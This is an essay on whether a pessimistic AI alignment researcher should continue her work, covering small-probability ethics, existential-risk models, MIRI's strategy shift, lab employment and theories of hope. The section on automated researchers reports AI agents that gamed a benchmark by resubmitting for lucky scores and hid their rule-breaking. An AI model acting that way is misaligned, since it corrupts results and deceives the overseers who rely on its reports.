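A critic can dismiss Ruth's contribution only with a stricter rule that ignores small differences in probability. Kosonen objects to such a rule with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Suppose there are three million interceptors, each cheap to launch and each with a one-in-a-million chance of working. Launching them all would have a 95% chance of stopping the asteroid. But if everyone in charge of an interceptor ignores differences of one in a million, nobody will launch one.

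A commenter on the summary of Kosonen's paper asks why Ruth should care what the whole group could achieve, when she can't choose for the group. That is a fair question, but the rule fails even without a group. If one commander controlled all three million interceptors and applied the rule to each in turn, she would launch none of them. She could avoid this by choosing a plan for all of them at once, but then what she should do under the rule depends on how she divides up her decisions. Ruth has the same problem, because she could treat her career as one decision or as a separate decision each day.

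Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to reject projects like Ruth's without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Seatbelts are the weakest comparison because, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* observes, people adopt them as a lifelong habit, and the lifetime risk is far from tiny. The same post denies that seatbelts justify arbitrary sacrifices at odds of one in a million, and Ruth's whole career is such a sacrifice.

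Voting is a closer comparison. Suppose a voter has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better government would make each of 50 million people £100 better off. Her vote is worth £500 to other people on average, and hardly anyone would call her a fanatic for spending half an hour on it. A career in alignment takes far more time, but the odds of making a difference are no worse.

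Safety engineers also work with small probabilities. If a better valve lowers a reactor's risk of meltdown by one in a million per year, any one plant will almost certainly never need it. Installed in 400 reactors for 40 years, such valves have a 1.6% chance of preventing a meltdown. A regulator who dismissed the benefit at each plant as too small to matter would miss this combined effect.

But Ruth can't test her estimate of one in a million the way the engineer can test valves. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low objective chances, like those of a lottery, from low credences like Ruth's, and considers rounding the credences down to zero. Being unable to test her figure seems a good reason for Ruth not to rely on it much, but a poor reason to replace it with zero, since the true figure could as easily be higher. She can also agree with Kokotajlo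 that it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else if the odds were one in a quadrillion.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument but disputes that survival now would secure an enormous future. *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

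Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive it, the expected total is 1/r centuries, counting this one. So the gain is

(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A pessimist who expects the danger to continue can't appeal to a billion years of future people, because she doesn't think they will exist.

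For Ruth, the value of future generations depends on the risk after this century. By Kosonen's population figures, a century contains almost 14 billion lives, so each expected century adds about 11,000 lives to the value of her career.

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Value of Ruth's contribution, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 1.3 | 14,000 |
| 20% | 5 | 55,000 |
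| 1% | 100 | 1.1 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11 million |

If every later century is as dangerous as Ruth thinks this one is, future generations only about double the 6,600 lives she had before.

Her best reply is that the danger is temporary. Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing the risk very valuable again, provided the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century from then on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. He compares this to personal risk. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, but someone who faces that chance every day for a year would do better to enjoy the time, because they will almost certainly die whatever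 they do.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting the risk to fall, including growing wisdom and the settlement of space, and finds them too weak. Colonies on Mars would help against asteroids, but a few colonists would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself might end the danger, so his conclusion covers only arguments that don't appeal to AI.

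That is the reason Ruth would give. Most of the risk she sees comes from one transition, and if people get through it with powerful systems that act as intended, those systems could help prevent pandemics and wars. They could also help someone invent worse weapons, so she shouldn't be confident that later risk will be low. But if she has even a 10% credence that it will fall to 0.1% per century, she can expect at least 100 centuries, which makes her contribution worth over a million lives. A 10% credence is well within the range that people take seriously.

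Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also criticises people who calculate these values for confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over all time, ignoring the other dangers that would remain, and neglecting how populations change. The last point applies to the table above, which assumes 11 billion people in every century. Many demographers expect the world's population to shrink, so that figure may be far too high.

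### If only living people count

None of this affects the 6,600 lives. Thorstad himself says that his arguments do little against work whose benefits to people alive today are enough to justify it. The question is whether Ruth could do more for those people in another way.

Suppose Ruth could take a better-paid job and give $100,000 a year to a malaria charity for ten years. Kosonen estimates that $10,000 saves 2.5 lives, so her million dollars would save 250. Her research is still about 27 times better, or perhaps 18 times, since a child saved from malaria has more years ahead than the average person alive today. But the research would be no better than the donations if her chance of making the difference were one in 27 million instead of one in a million, and she can't rule that out.

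On Kosonen's deliberately cautious figures, the malaria charity saves more people per dollar than AI safety work. She assumes that the risk of extinction from AI this century is 0.1% and that a billion dollars would remove a hundredth of that risk. Spending $10,000 on AI safety would then save 0.8 living people on average, about a third of what the charity achieves. If the risk is 5%, the median answer in a survey of experts, the same money saves about 40. Here a higher risk does make the work more valuable, as long as people can still remove the same share of it, because the calculation doesn't depend on what happens in later centuries.

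Ruth would also have to accept a gamble. If all 5,000 researchers in her field gave $1 million each to the charity, and it could keep saving lives at the same price, they would save 1.25 million people. If they doubled the odds of success instead, they would raise humanity's chance of survival by about 1.4 percentage points, under the mixed credences that reduced Ruth's share to one in 300,000. They would have about one chance in 74 of saving more than 8 billion people, and would otherwise save nobody. On average, that is some 110 million lives. A person could turn that gamble down out of caution and still believe that small probabilities matter.

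## Continuing, changing direction or stopping

On the figures so far, another ten years of Ruth's research would save 6,600 living people in expectation, and a million dollars given to a malaria charity would save 250. That is a strong reason to stay in research if donating is her next-best option, but she has other options too. Staying has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best option she gives up. If that option would save 20,000 people, the expected 6,600 would be a weak reason to stay.

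Four hypothetical researchers share all of Ruth's credences, including the 5%, and each would save 6,600 people in expectation by carrying on. They differ only in what else they could do. The figures are invented, except the charity's.

| Best alternative | Expected lives it saves | Better choice on this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Earn more and give $1 million to a malaria charity | 250 | Stay |
| Start a neglected alignment project that raises the chance of a working solution in time by 3 in a million | 20,000 | Change project |
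| Take a policy job that raises the chance of surviving without a solution by 2 in a million | 16,000 | Move to policy |
| Spend the years at home with two small children | None | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because lives saved is the wrong measure for it. Many moral philosophers hold that people may give extra weight to their own children and plans. Someone who agrees can leave alignment research for her family without being wrong about the odds.

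Low odds also affect private life. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has not added to his retirement savings in a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Pessimism is a reason to favour a summer with one's children, which is worth having whatever happens afterwards, over a pension, which is useful only to someone who lives to spend it. Ruth, who gives humanity a 24% chance, therefore has a reason to save less. She has a weaker reason to save nothing, because the first savings are the ones that would keep her out of poverty in old age.

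### Which part of the problem to work on

Ruth's pessimism bears on the choice between technical research and policy as well. Let s be the chance that someone solves alignment (20% on her figures), a the chance that developers then adopt the solution in time (25%), and w the chance that humanity survives without a solution in use (20%). If survival is certain with one, then

chance of survival = sa + (1 − sa)w

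On Ruth's estimates, raising s by one percentage point adds 0.20 points to the chance of survival, and raising a by one point adds 0.16. Raising w by one point adds 0.95, because she puts the chance that no solution will be in use at 95%. On the estimates of her optimistic colleague Tomas, one-point increases in s, a and w add 0.225, 0.24 and 0.40 points. Raising w therefore adds almost five times as much as raising s by the same amount on Ruth's estimates, but less than twice as much on Tomas's.

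The main way to raise w is to stop anyone from building the dangerous systems. That may be so difficult that raising w by a point takes far more than five times as much effort as raising s by a point, in which case Ruth should stay with her detector. But people who expect less from alignment research should look harder at ways of doing without it.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI reached a similar conclusion about its own work after two decades. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to hasten smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It spent some years building a community of people who cared about the problem. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and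 make decisions. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering.

In December 2020 Soares, then the institute's chief executive, reported that this programme had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. One employee later called it the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. The institute spent the next two years looking for better plans and supporting research on a smaller scale. Yudkowsky published his "Death With Dignity" post during this period.

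In 2023, the institute lost more of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-4 was more capable than some of the institute's staff had expected. But it became more hopeful about policy. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Malo Bourgon, the institute's new chief executive, attended a Senate forum on AI that the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon then announced that the institute would probably put policy and communication before research. He thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan the institute knew of seemed even less likely to.

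Stewart (2024) reported in *April 2024 newsletter* that MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. One staff member dissented on record, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and that influencing decision-makers at the AI companies would achieve more in the next few years than hoping for substantial regulation.

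By 2025 the institute's position was that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). That September Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book with the same message. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year. About seven people worked on communication, another team drafted an international agreement to halt development, and a small amount of alignment research continued.

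MIRI has kept to this course in 2026. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily news service on AI and listed op-eds, debates, a sample treaty and six new papers on technical governance. In November, MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) complained that the advertisement never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone, so it mostly persuades people that extinction would be bad. Another reader thought this mattered less because plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

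Although MIRI gave alignment low odds and lost faith in its main technical programme in 2020, it moved its main effort only when another plan looked more promising, though still unlikely to work. This seems the right way to respond to low odds, because whether to continue with a plan depends on the alternatives. If two plans require the same resources, one with a 2% chance of success is worth dropping for one with a 4% chance, but worth keeping if the best alternative has a 1% chance. MIRI also deserves credit for changing direction despite having invested twenty years in technical research.

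It is harder to say whether MIRI compared the two plans correctly. MIRI has won attention, but no government has agreed to a halt, and nobody can measure how much the chance of one has changed. One critic of the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from technical work. The decision also rested on an estimate of alignment's difficulty that many researchers reject. Someone who agrees with Karnofsky that the field isn't stuck at the bottom of the success curve could reason as MIRI did and stay in technical research. Someone who accepts MIRI's odds but is much better at experiments than at persuading officials could do the same.

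The time left can change the comparison too. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if there is no slowdown, so he ranks projects by whether they can produce results within 6 to 12 months. He recommends that most people outside technical work press AI companies to slow down voluntarily or lobby California to make them. Technical people could build the measurements a pause would need, though he wants some to stay on alignment in case superintelligence comes soon. If Ruth's detector needs three more years and she sees an even chance that the decisive systems will arrive before then, her estimate of 6,600 lives saved falls to 3,300.

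### Inside or outside the companies

People who decide to keep working on alignment must also decide whom to work for. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked researchers who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that safety work there is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected each company's claim that it must win the race because only it would behave well. But he acknowledged "real reasons to continue" inside, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

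The choices of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger show how little the odds determine whether someone stays or leaves. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) recounts that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested. Hubinger shared his fears but stayed, saying that the company was trying its best. Researchers had resigned from AI companies with such warnings before, but according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, this case differed because important staff who remained endorsed the warning.

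Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news. Benton joined METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that former colleagues face a dilemma, because less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while outsiders cannot see what is happening inside the companies, and chose a job that might let them see it.

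The argument that somebody else would do the work anyway supports both leaving and staying. If Ruth's replacement would be nearly as good, her leaving would do little harm to the company's safety work, but it would also do little to slow the race if the replacement helped the company move just as fast. The effect of her leaving therefore depends on the difference between her and the replacement, plus whatever she does in her next job.

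A better argument for staying is that insiders can get their methods used. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025), for instance, explains joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Ruth gives a solution a 25% chance of adoption. If building her detector inside a company raised that to 50% for her own contribution, her 0.8 in a million would double to 1.6 in a million. Moving inside would then be worthwhile as long as her presence did less than 0.8 in a million of extra harm, for example by making the company faster or more respectable. She has no good way to measure that harm. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* likewise calls the impact of these jobs hard to assess, and advises readers to avoid some roles.

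Insiders might also warn the world at a critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* raises three doubts about this plan: companies will share the most important facts only with senior staff, a person can sound the alarm only once, and a warning needs clear evidence. Coxon's resignation partly weakens the first doubt, because he was not a senior figure and his post had more than 115 million views. But he was warning about a general danger that others had already described, and a secret loss of control might be much harder for someone in his position to discover.

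People who stay now can still leave later, and others tend to listen to former employees. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* mentions an OpenAI whistleblower who testified to a Senate committee. But the option to leave is less valuable if people who stay gradually lose the ability to see when they should go. Bengio says this happened to him. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

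### When AI agents do the research

AI systems can now do part of Ruth's job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again. On all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

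The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method overtook the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long at about $4 an hour each costs about $128, before the cost of training, while eight hours of one person's time at the $150 an hour they were paid costs $1,200.

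The contest was uneven. The people could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people should choose the tests and refine what the agents find. They also excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others had concealed that they were breaking the rules. Agents also did no better when they started from a human idea, which matters more for Ruth.

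AI models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score safety proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident that one proposal was clearly better. The best model picked the better proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. The human judgments are not a very reliable standard either, since the researchers' estimated agreement with one another before discussion was only 53%.

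The effect on Ruth's contribution depends on whether agents replace her work or depend on it. If they add nine times as much effort as people now supply, and a year of an agent's work substitutes for a year of hers, then with logarithmic returns her work is worth a tenth as much, and 6,600 lives become 660. That is still more than 250, but it makes changing jobs more attractive. If the agents need people to decide what to measure and to notice when a good score is meaningless, her judgment is scarce and becomes more valuable.

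In deception research, agents can lower a model's score on a deception test. Deciding whether the test detects deception is harder, because it requires working out what a model believes and intends. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on hard-to-supervise tasks like this, agents may produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone falsely confident. Ruth would do well to shift some of her time from inventing training methods to looking for cases where the tests fail.

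### Work that might do harm

Safety research could make things worse by creating false confidence. If Ruth's detector misses the deception that matters, a company might release a model that it would otherwise have held back. Not knowing whether one's work does more good than harm is called sign uncertainty, because the net effect could be positive or negative.

The 2026 post *A simple argument for trying less hard* argues that people who work on the long-term future need to keep their judgment sound because they are very unsure whether their effect is good. Trying very hard distorts judgment and leaves less time to reflect, so the post concludes that, other things being equal, they should try less hard.

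The post lists many possible harms. Bad regulation could concentrate power or raise the risk of war between great powers, and activism could turn people against the cause. Safety research could speed up AI or make careless companies look responsible. Attempts to control AI systems could make those systems hostile, or wrong them if they have moral status. Preventing an AI takeover could make a takeover by a few people more likely, which might be worse. The post's author is sceptical of several of these concerns, but some have already led people to act. Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic partly because he was no longer confident that its existence made the world better (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*).

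The post quotes Karnofsky on the odds that such work does good: "I tend to think it's worse than 51⁄49." He still calls AI safety a great cause and is excited to work in it. Whether these views are consistent depends on what the odds describe. Suppose Ruth's work does either the good she estimates or an equally large harm. At odds of 51 to 49, its expected value falls by 98%, from 6,600 lives to 132, which is fewer than the charity would save.

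But the odds could be that close for a harmless reason. Suppose her research has a benefit of one unit, and the other effects of her career, such as a remark that annoys an influential official, add a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 40 units. The chance that her total effect is good is then about 51%, but its expected value is still one unit. Giving to charity also has unforeseeable effects. She should worry about harms that don't average out, as when a line of research reliably makes AI more capable.

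The post gives little support for its claim that trying hard distorts judgment. It calls the claim well known in psychology and adds that an AI model wrote the sentence. Psychologists have found something close to it. In an experiment by Ziva Kunda, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, and men showed no such difference. In her 1990 review of research on motivated reasoning, Kunda concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions they want when they can find reasonable-looking grounds for them, but that wanting to be accurate makes them think more carefully. This evidence suggests that having a stake in the answer distorts judgment, and a researcher who works twenty hours a week can have as large a stake as one who works eighty.

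An experiment by Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney in 1989 comes closer to the post's claim. People who had just been planning how to carry out a project overestimated their control over a light that came on regardless of what they did. People who had been weighing an undecided question judged their control more accurately. Being in the middle of carrying out a plan does seem to make people too optimistic about their influence. But the experiment compared planning with deliberating over a short session, and did not test whether people who work harder for years judge worse. It is better evidence for setting aside time to reconsider the plan than for putting less effort into it.

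The post also suggests that wanting and believing are hard to tell apart, since both are expectations about the world. One reader objected that beliefs concern what is already true and wants concern what is not. That is right, but a person can know the difference and still let one affect the other. A more practical problem is that the argument will appeal most to careful people. If they slow down and the reckless do not, a larger share of the field's work will come from people who never ask whether they are doing harm.

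The post doesn't say how much less effort people should make, and the answer depends on how close the chances of doing good and harm are. Suppose Ruth spends a tenth of her research time looking for ways her work could backfire, and the work's good and bad effects would be equally large. If her work has a 51% chance of doing good, the search is worthwhile if it raises that chance to 51.2%. If the chance is already 90%, the search would have to raise it above 94%. Spending an afternoon every fortnight with someone who wants to prove her detector useless would take up about half of the time she set aside.

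## What hope is and when it is reasonable

Suppose Ruth has compared her options and decided to stay in alignment research. She still has to debug experiments while believing that the overall effort has a 5% chance of success. Her friends tell her not to lose hope. Whether that is good advice depends on what hope is and whether she can have it at 5% without fooling herself.

Philosophers who write about hope usually begin with the "standard account", though most go on to reject it. On this account, to hope for something is to desire it and believe that it is possible but not certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) quotes two versions. In 1963, R. S. Downie required the outcome to be physically possible, not just logically possible. It could be improbable, but not certain. In 1969, J. P. Day required only that a person wish for the outcome and give it some probability,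 "however small". Neither set a minimum probability. Ruth wants developers to have a working solution in time and thinks there is a 5% chance that they will, so she hopes for it on both versions.

The uncertainty can be about something already settled. People hope that a parcel arrived on time or that relatives had a safe trip home. Ruth can likewise hope that alignment has been a manageable problem all along, although no amount of work will change whether it is.

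Several other attitudes are easy to confuse with hope:

| Attitude | Does the person want the outcome? | How likely does she think it is? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | Yes | Possible, not certain | Ruth on a solution that developers adopt in time (5%) |
| Optimism | Yes | Likely | Ruth on her own detector (60%) |
| Expectation | Not necessarily | Likely | Ruth on the release of more capable models next year |
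| Wishing | Yes | Anything, including impossible | Ruth on companies having slowed down five years ago |
| Despair | Yes, and she suffers over it | Very unlikely or impossible | A colleague who can no longer bear to read new papers |

The difference between hope and optimism matters most for Ruth. To become optimistic about alignment, she would have to raise her estimate of success without new evidence, but she can hope without changing it. Hope is harder to separate from expectation. Dentsoras (2026) objects that the standard conditions for hope are so loose that expectation also meets them. Someone who wants a solution and is 99% sure of getting one meets both conditions, but we would normally say that she expects it.

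Hoping differs from wishing partly in what people do about it. Mason (2021), in *Hoping and Intending*, proposes that hoping for something means valuing it, regarding it as uncertain and shaping one's intentions accordingly. If a competitor says she hopes to win but buys a ticket home that leaves before the final, and can't afford another, we doubt that she means it. Mason also discusses Viktor Frankl's memoir of the concentration camps, in which prisoners who had lost hope smoked cigarettes they could have traded for food. By Mason's standard, Ruth hopes that a solution will be used if she writes her code so that a company could run it. If she wrote it only to get a paper published, she might merely wish the field well.

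### Two patients with the same chance

The most influential challenge to the standard account is an example by the philosopher Adrienne Martin, quoted in Milona's *Philosophy of Hope* (2020). Alan and Bess have cancer and join an early trial of an experimental drug. They know that the chance of a cure is below 1%, and they want one equally. Alan hopes the drug will work, but he stresses how poor the chance is and says he joined mainly to help future patients. Bess agrees that the drug will almost certainly fail her, but the slim possibility of a cure keeps her going and is her main reason for taking part. Bess seems to hope much more than Alan does, though they have the same desire and the same belief.

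Meirav (2009), in *The nature of hope*, objected more broadly that the standard account counts some cases of despair as hope. In his main example, from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, two prisoners, Andy and Red, both long to escape and agree about the chances. Andy lives in hope of escaping, while Red thinks hoping would threaten his sanity.

Ruth's colleague Ines resembles Alan. Ines also puts the chance that alignment succeeds at 5%, and she says she wants it to succeed as much as Ruth does. When asked why they stay, Ines talks about the fraud that a deception detector could prevent this year, and Ruth talks about the 5% chance. A theory of hope ought to explain this difference.

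### What might explain the difference

Meirav thinks that hope also depends on how a person sees the outside factor that will decide the outcome, such as nature, God or other people. Someone who sees that factor as good will hope, and someone who doesn't will despair. A sailor who believes the gods favour her can hope to survive a voyage, but a sailor who thinks the gods are indifferent cannot, even if he gives himself the same chance of surviving.

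For Ruth, the main outside factor is the companies that would have to adopt a solution. She doesn't think they are on her side, since she expects three in four solutions to go unused. Meirav would have to say that Ruth despairs, but she might well hope that a solution will be used in spite of them. Milona's *Finding Hope* gives a similar counterexample, a person who hopes that a thoroughly corrupt political system will somehow produce a good result. Meirav's theory also has trouble with lotteries, because people can hope to win one without thinking that anything is working in their favour.

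Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, compares strong hope to precaution. A homeowner who has agreed a price of $100,000 with a builder would be wise to plan as if the work will cost $110,000, whatever she believes about the price. Similarly, a hopeful person acts as if something good will happen, or has a good chance of happening, to guard against losing heart. Many people find a 10% chance so depressing that they try less hard, which lowers the chance further. Pettit writes that by acting on the hopeful assumption, they can "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". The assumption also keeps them steady when the evidence shifts from week to week. He denies that this is self-deception, because they can openly admit what they are doing, as the homeowner can.

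Martin objects that Bess could hope wholeheartedly and still prepare for her death, to spare her family trouble. Ruth has a further reason not to plan her career as if success were likely. Policy work looks promising to her largely because she doubts that a solution will be in use in time, and such a plan would ignore that doubt.

Pettit adds that a hopeful person may ask others not to take her through the evidence against her. That may do a patient little harm, but Ruth's job is largely to look for such evidence. Pettit's strategy might help her through a bad month on a project she has already chosen, but it is a poor way to choose a project.

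In Martin's own theory, set out in *How We Hope* (2013), hopeful people don't need to pretend, because they accept the chances as they are and treat them as good enough. She thinks hope in the fullest sense has four parts. The person desires the outcome, believes it is possible, treats its probability as a licence to plan for it, imagine it and look forward to it, and treats her desire and what is good about the outcome as sufficient reason to do so. Bess, unlike Alan, treats her small chance as a licence. The theory also fits Ruth well. She knows that 5% is low, but she thinks it high enough to justify planning the next experiment and picturing a company using the result, whereas Ines thinks that picturing it is a waste of time.

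But people can have strong hopes that they disapprove of. The philosopher Luc Bovens describes a spectator at a car race who is ashamed of hoping to see a crash. Ruth might catch herself hoping that a rival's method fails so that companies will turn to hers. She would not give herself licence for this hope, but it could take up more of her attention than any hope she approves of. Milona concludes that Martin has described a way of relating to a hope rather than a way of hoping.

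Jack Kwong, another philosopher, proposed in 2019 that a hopeful person sees a way the outcome could come about and regards it as a genuine possibility. Ruth can describe how her detector might catch a deceptive model shortly before release, after which the company adopts it and competitors follow because they don't want to look careless. Ines could recite the same steps without taking them seriously. But people can also have hope before they see a path. Milona imagines someone in despair over the melting ice caps whose hope returns as soon as she hears from a credible scientist that there may be a solution, before she has any idea what it is. Christiano's hope that AI systems will solve alignment is partly like this, since he can say what might find the answer but not what the answer would be. Kwong also leaves it unclear what makes a path seem genuine, if not its probability. His idea works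 better as advice, since a researcher who has lost hope could try writing down the steps by which things might go well.

Kwong argues in a later paper, *How to theorize about Hope*, that much of this dispute comes from using one word for two things, hoping and being hopeful. A prisoner hours from execution can hope for a pardon without being hopeful about getting one. Hoping requires little more than the standard account says. Being hopeful means having a favourable view of the chances, and two people can differ in this while agreeing on the probability. Alan and Bess both hope, but Bess is more hopeful. Ruth can therefore say, truthfully and in ordinary language, that she hopes for success but isn't hopeful about it.

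Milona thinks the standard account needs only a small change. For a person to hope, her belief that the outcome is possible must directly affect how her desire motivates her, what it makes her notice and how it feels. Suppose a diner wants a slice of pie and takes it for granted that she will get one. When she learns that the restaurant often runs out, she begins to hope, and she tries to catch the waiter's eye. Someone in despair may also believe that the outcome is possible, but the belief no longer affects her desire, which has become a mere wish.

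Milona also denies that Alan and Bess want a cure equally. A desire's strength depends on how much it motivates, how much attention it takes up and how intensely it feels, and Bess's seems stronger in all three ways. If the two desires matched in these ways, he says, we would no longer think that Bess hopes more, only that she approves of her hope and Alan doesn't. Milona's other explanation is that Alan's desire responds to a belief that he won't recover, alongside his belief that he might. Rioux, in *Hope*, finds this account of despair too demanding, because people can despair of something without having made up their minds that it won't happen.

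Even so, the repaired account handles Ruth and Ines better than its rivals do. Suppose both learned tomorrow that alignment was impossible. Ines would carry on preventing fraud, but Ruth would stop, or look for another way to protect people, because she had kept working for the sake of the 5% chance. If she found she would carry on exactly as before, she would have reason to suspect she was working from habit. She needn't think about her hope constantly. Milona describes "patient" hopes, like that of a woman who rarely thinks about working in a big-city art museum until a job comes up, and then thinks of little else.

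### When a hope is reasonable

People who call a hope unreasonable may mean that the person hoping has misjudged the odds, that the outcome isn't worth hoping for, or that hoping does her more harm than good. A hope can be reasonable in one of these senses but not in another. For example, believing that recovery is likely might comfort a patient and help him follow his treatment, but the belief would still be a mistake if the evidence suggested that recovery was unlikely.

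For a hope to be reasonable, the person's estimate of the odds must be accurate, but it can be low. Bess meets this requirement because she knows her chances as well as her doctors do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale among those who think that a rational hope must also have some minimum probability. Milona and Stockdale have argued that the strength of a hope should also match how encouraging the odds are, and Rioux explains that by this standard Bess hopes for the right thing but too strongly.

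But whether odds are encouraging must also depend on how much the outcome matters. A 5% chance that a shop has one's favourite ice cream isn't worth a long walk, while the same chance of a cure, as in the doctor's case, is worth a great deal of trouble. A hope becomes too strong when it keeps someone from planning for the likelier outcome, as it would if Bess refused to make a will, or if Ruth refused to discuss what anyone should do if alignment fails.

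The worth of the outcome is the easiest test for Ruth. A working solution that developers adopt in time would be worth hoping for if anything is. Whether the solution is hers matters far less, and the failure of her rival's method isn't worth hoping for.

The effects of hoping are more mixed. Bovens raises the worry that hoping exposes us to disappointment, when we would be just as pleased to get the thing without having hoped for it. He answers that hope can make success more likely, since a person who hopes for a job looks for vacancies and prepares for interviews. He also counts the pleasure of anticipation as good in itself. Martin allows that the right amount of hope can differ between people with the same odds. Bess may need hers to hold her life together, while Alan may need his energy to prepare for death. Similarly, Ines isn't making a mistake by hoping less than Ruth, as long as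 she does her work well without the extra hope.

Ruth's hope does not fail any of these tests just because she puts the chance of success at 5%. It would be irrational if she knew that alignment was impossible, like the perpetual-motion wheel, or if she had raised her estimate to 5% because she wanted success to be more likely.

Even if Ruth estimates the odds accurately, her hope can also keep her from noticing better aims. If she is so attached to her detector that she never looks at a neglected project that would save far more people, fewer people will be saved on average. She would be safer hoping for what the detector is meant to achieve, because that hope gives her a reason to switch when she finds a better method. Mason adds that plans based on hope have to be consistent with each other. Someone can hope to get each of two jobs if her plans for each are conditional on getting it, but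 she can't sensibly plan to do both at once. Ruth can likewise hope that governments halt AI development and that her method works if they don't.

### The case against hope

Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century pessimist, called hope a "folly of the heart". He thought people naturally hope more than they should, and that hope corrupts the intellect by making what they wish for look probable. He conceded that hope can sharpen perception and motivate thought, but believed it often keeps people from grasping important facts. He also didn't think hope made people happy, since even a fulfilled hope can disappoint.

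A small distortion could change Ruth's career. Suppose she is right that there is a 20% chance of someone solving alignment, but hope leads her to put the chance that the solution is adopted at 75% instead of 25%. Her estimate for alignment rises from 5% to 15%, which is still pessimistic. But by her estimates, a one-point rise in the chance of a solution now adds 0.60 points to the chance of survival instead of 0.20, while a one-point rise in the chance of surviving without a solution adds 0.85 points instead of 0.95. Work of the second kind, such as halting AI development, therefore appears to have an advantage of less than one and a half to one, when its actual advantage is still almost five to one.

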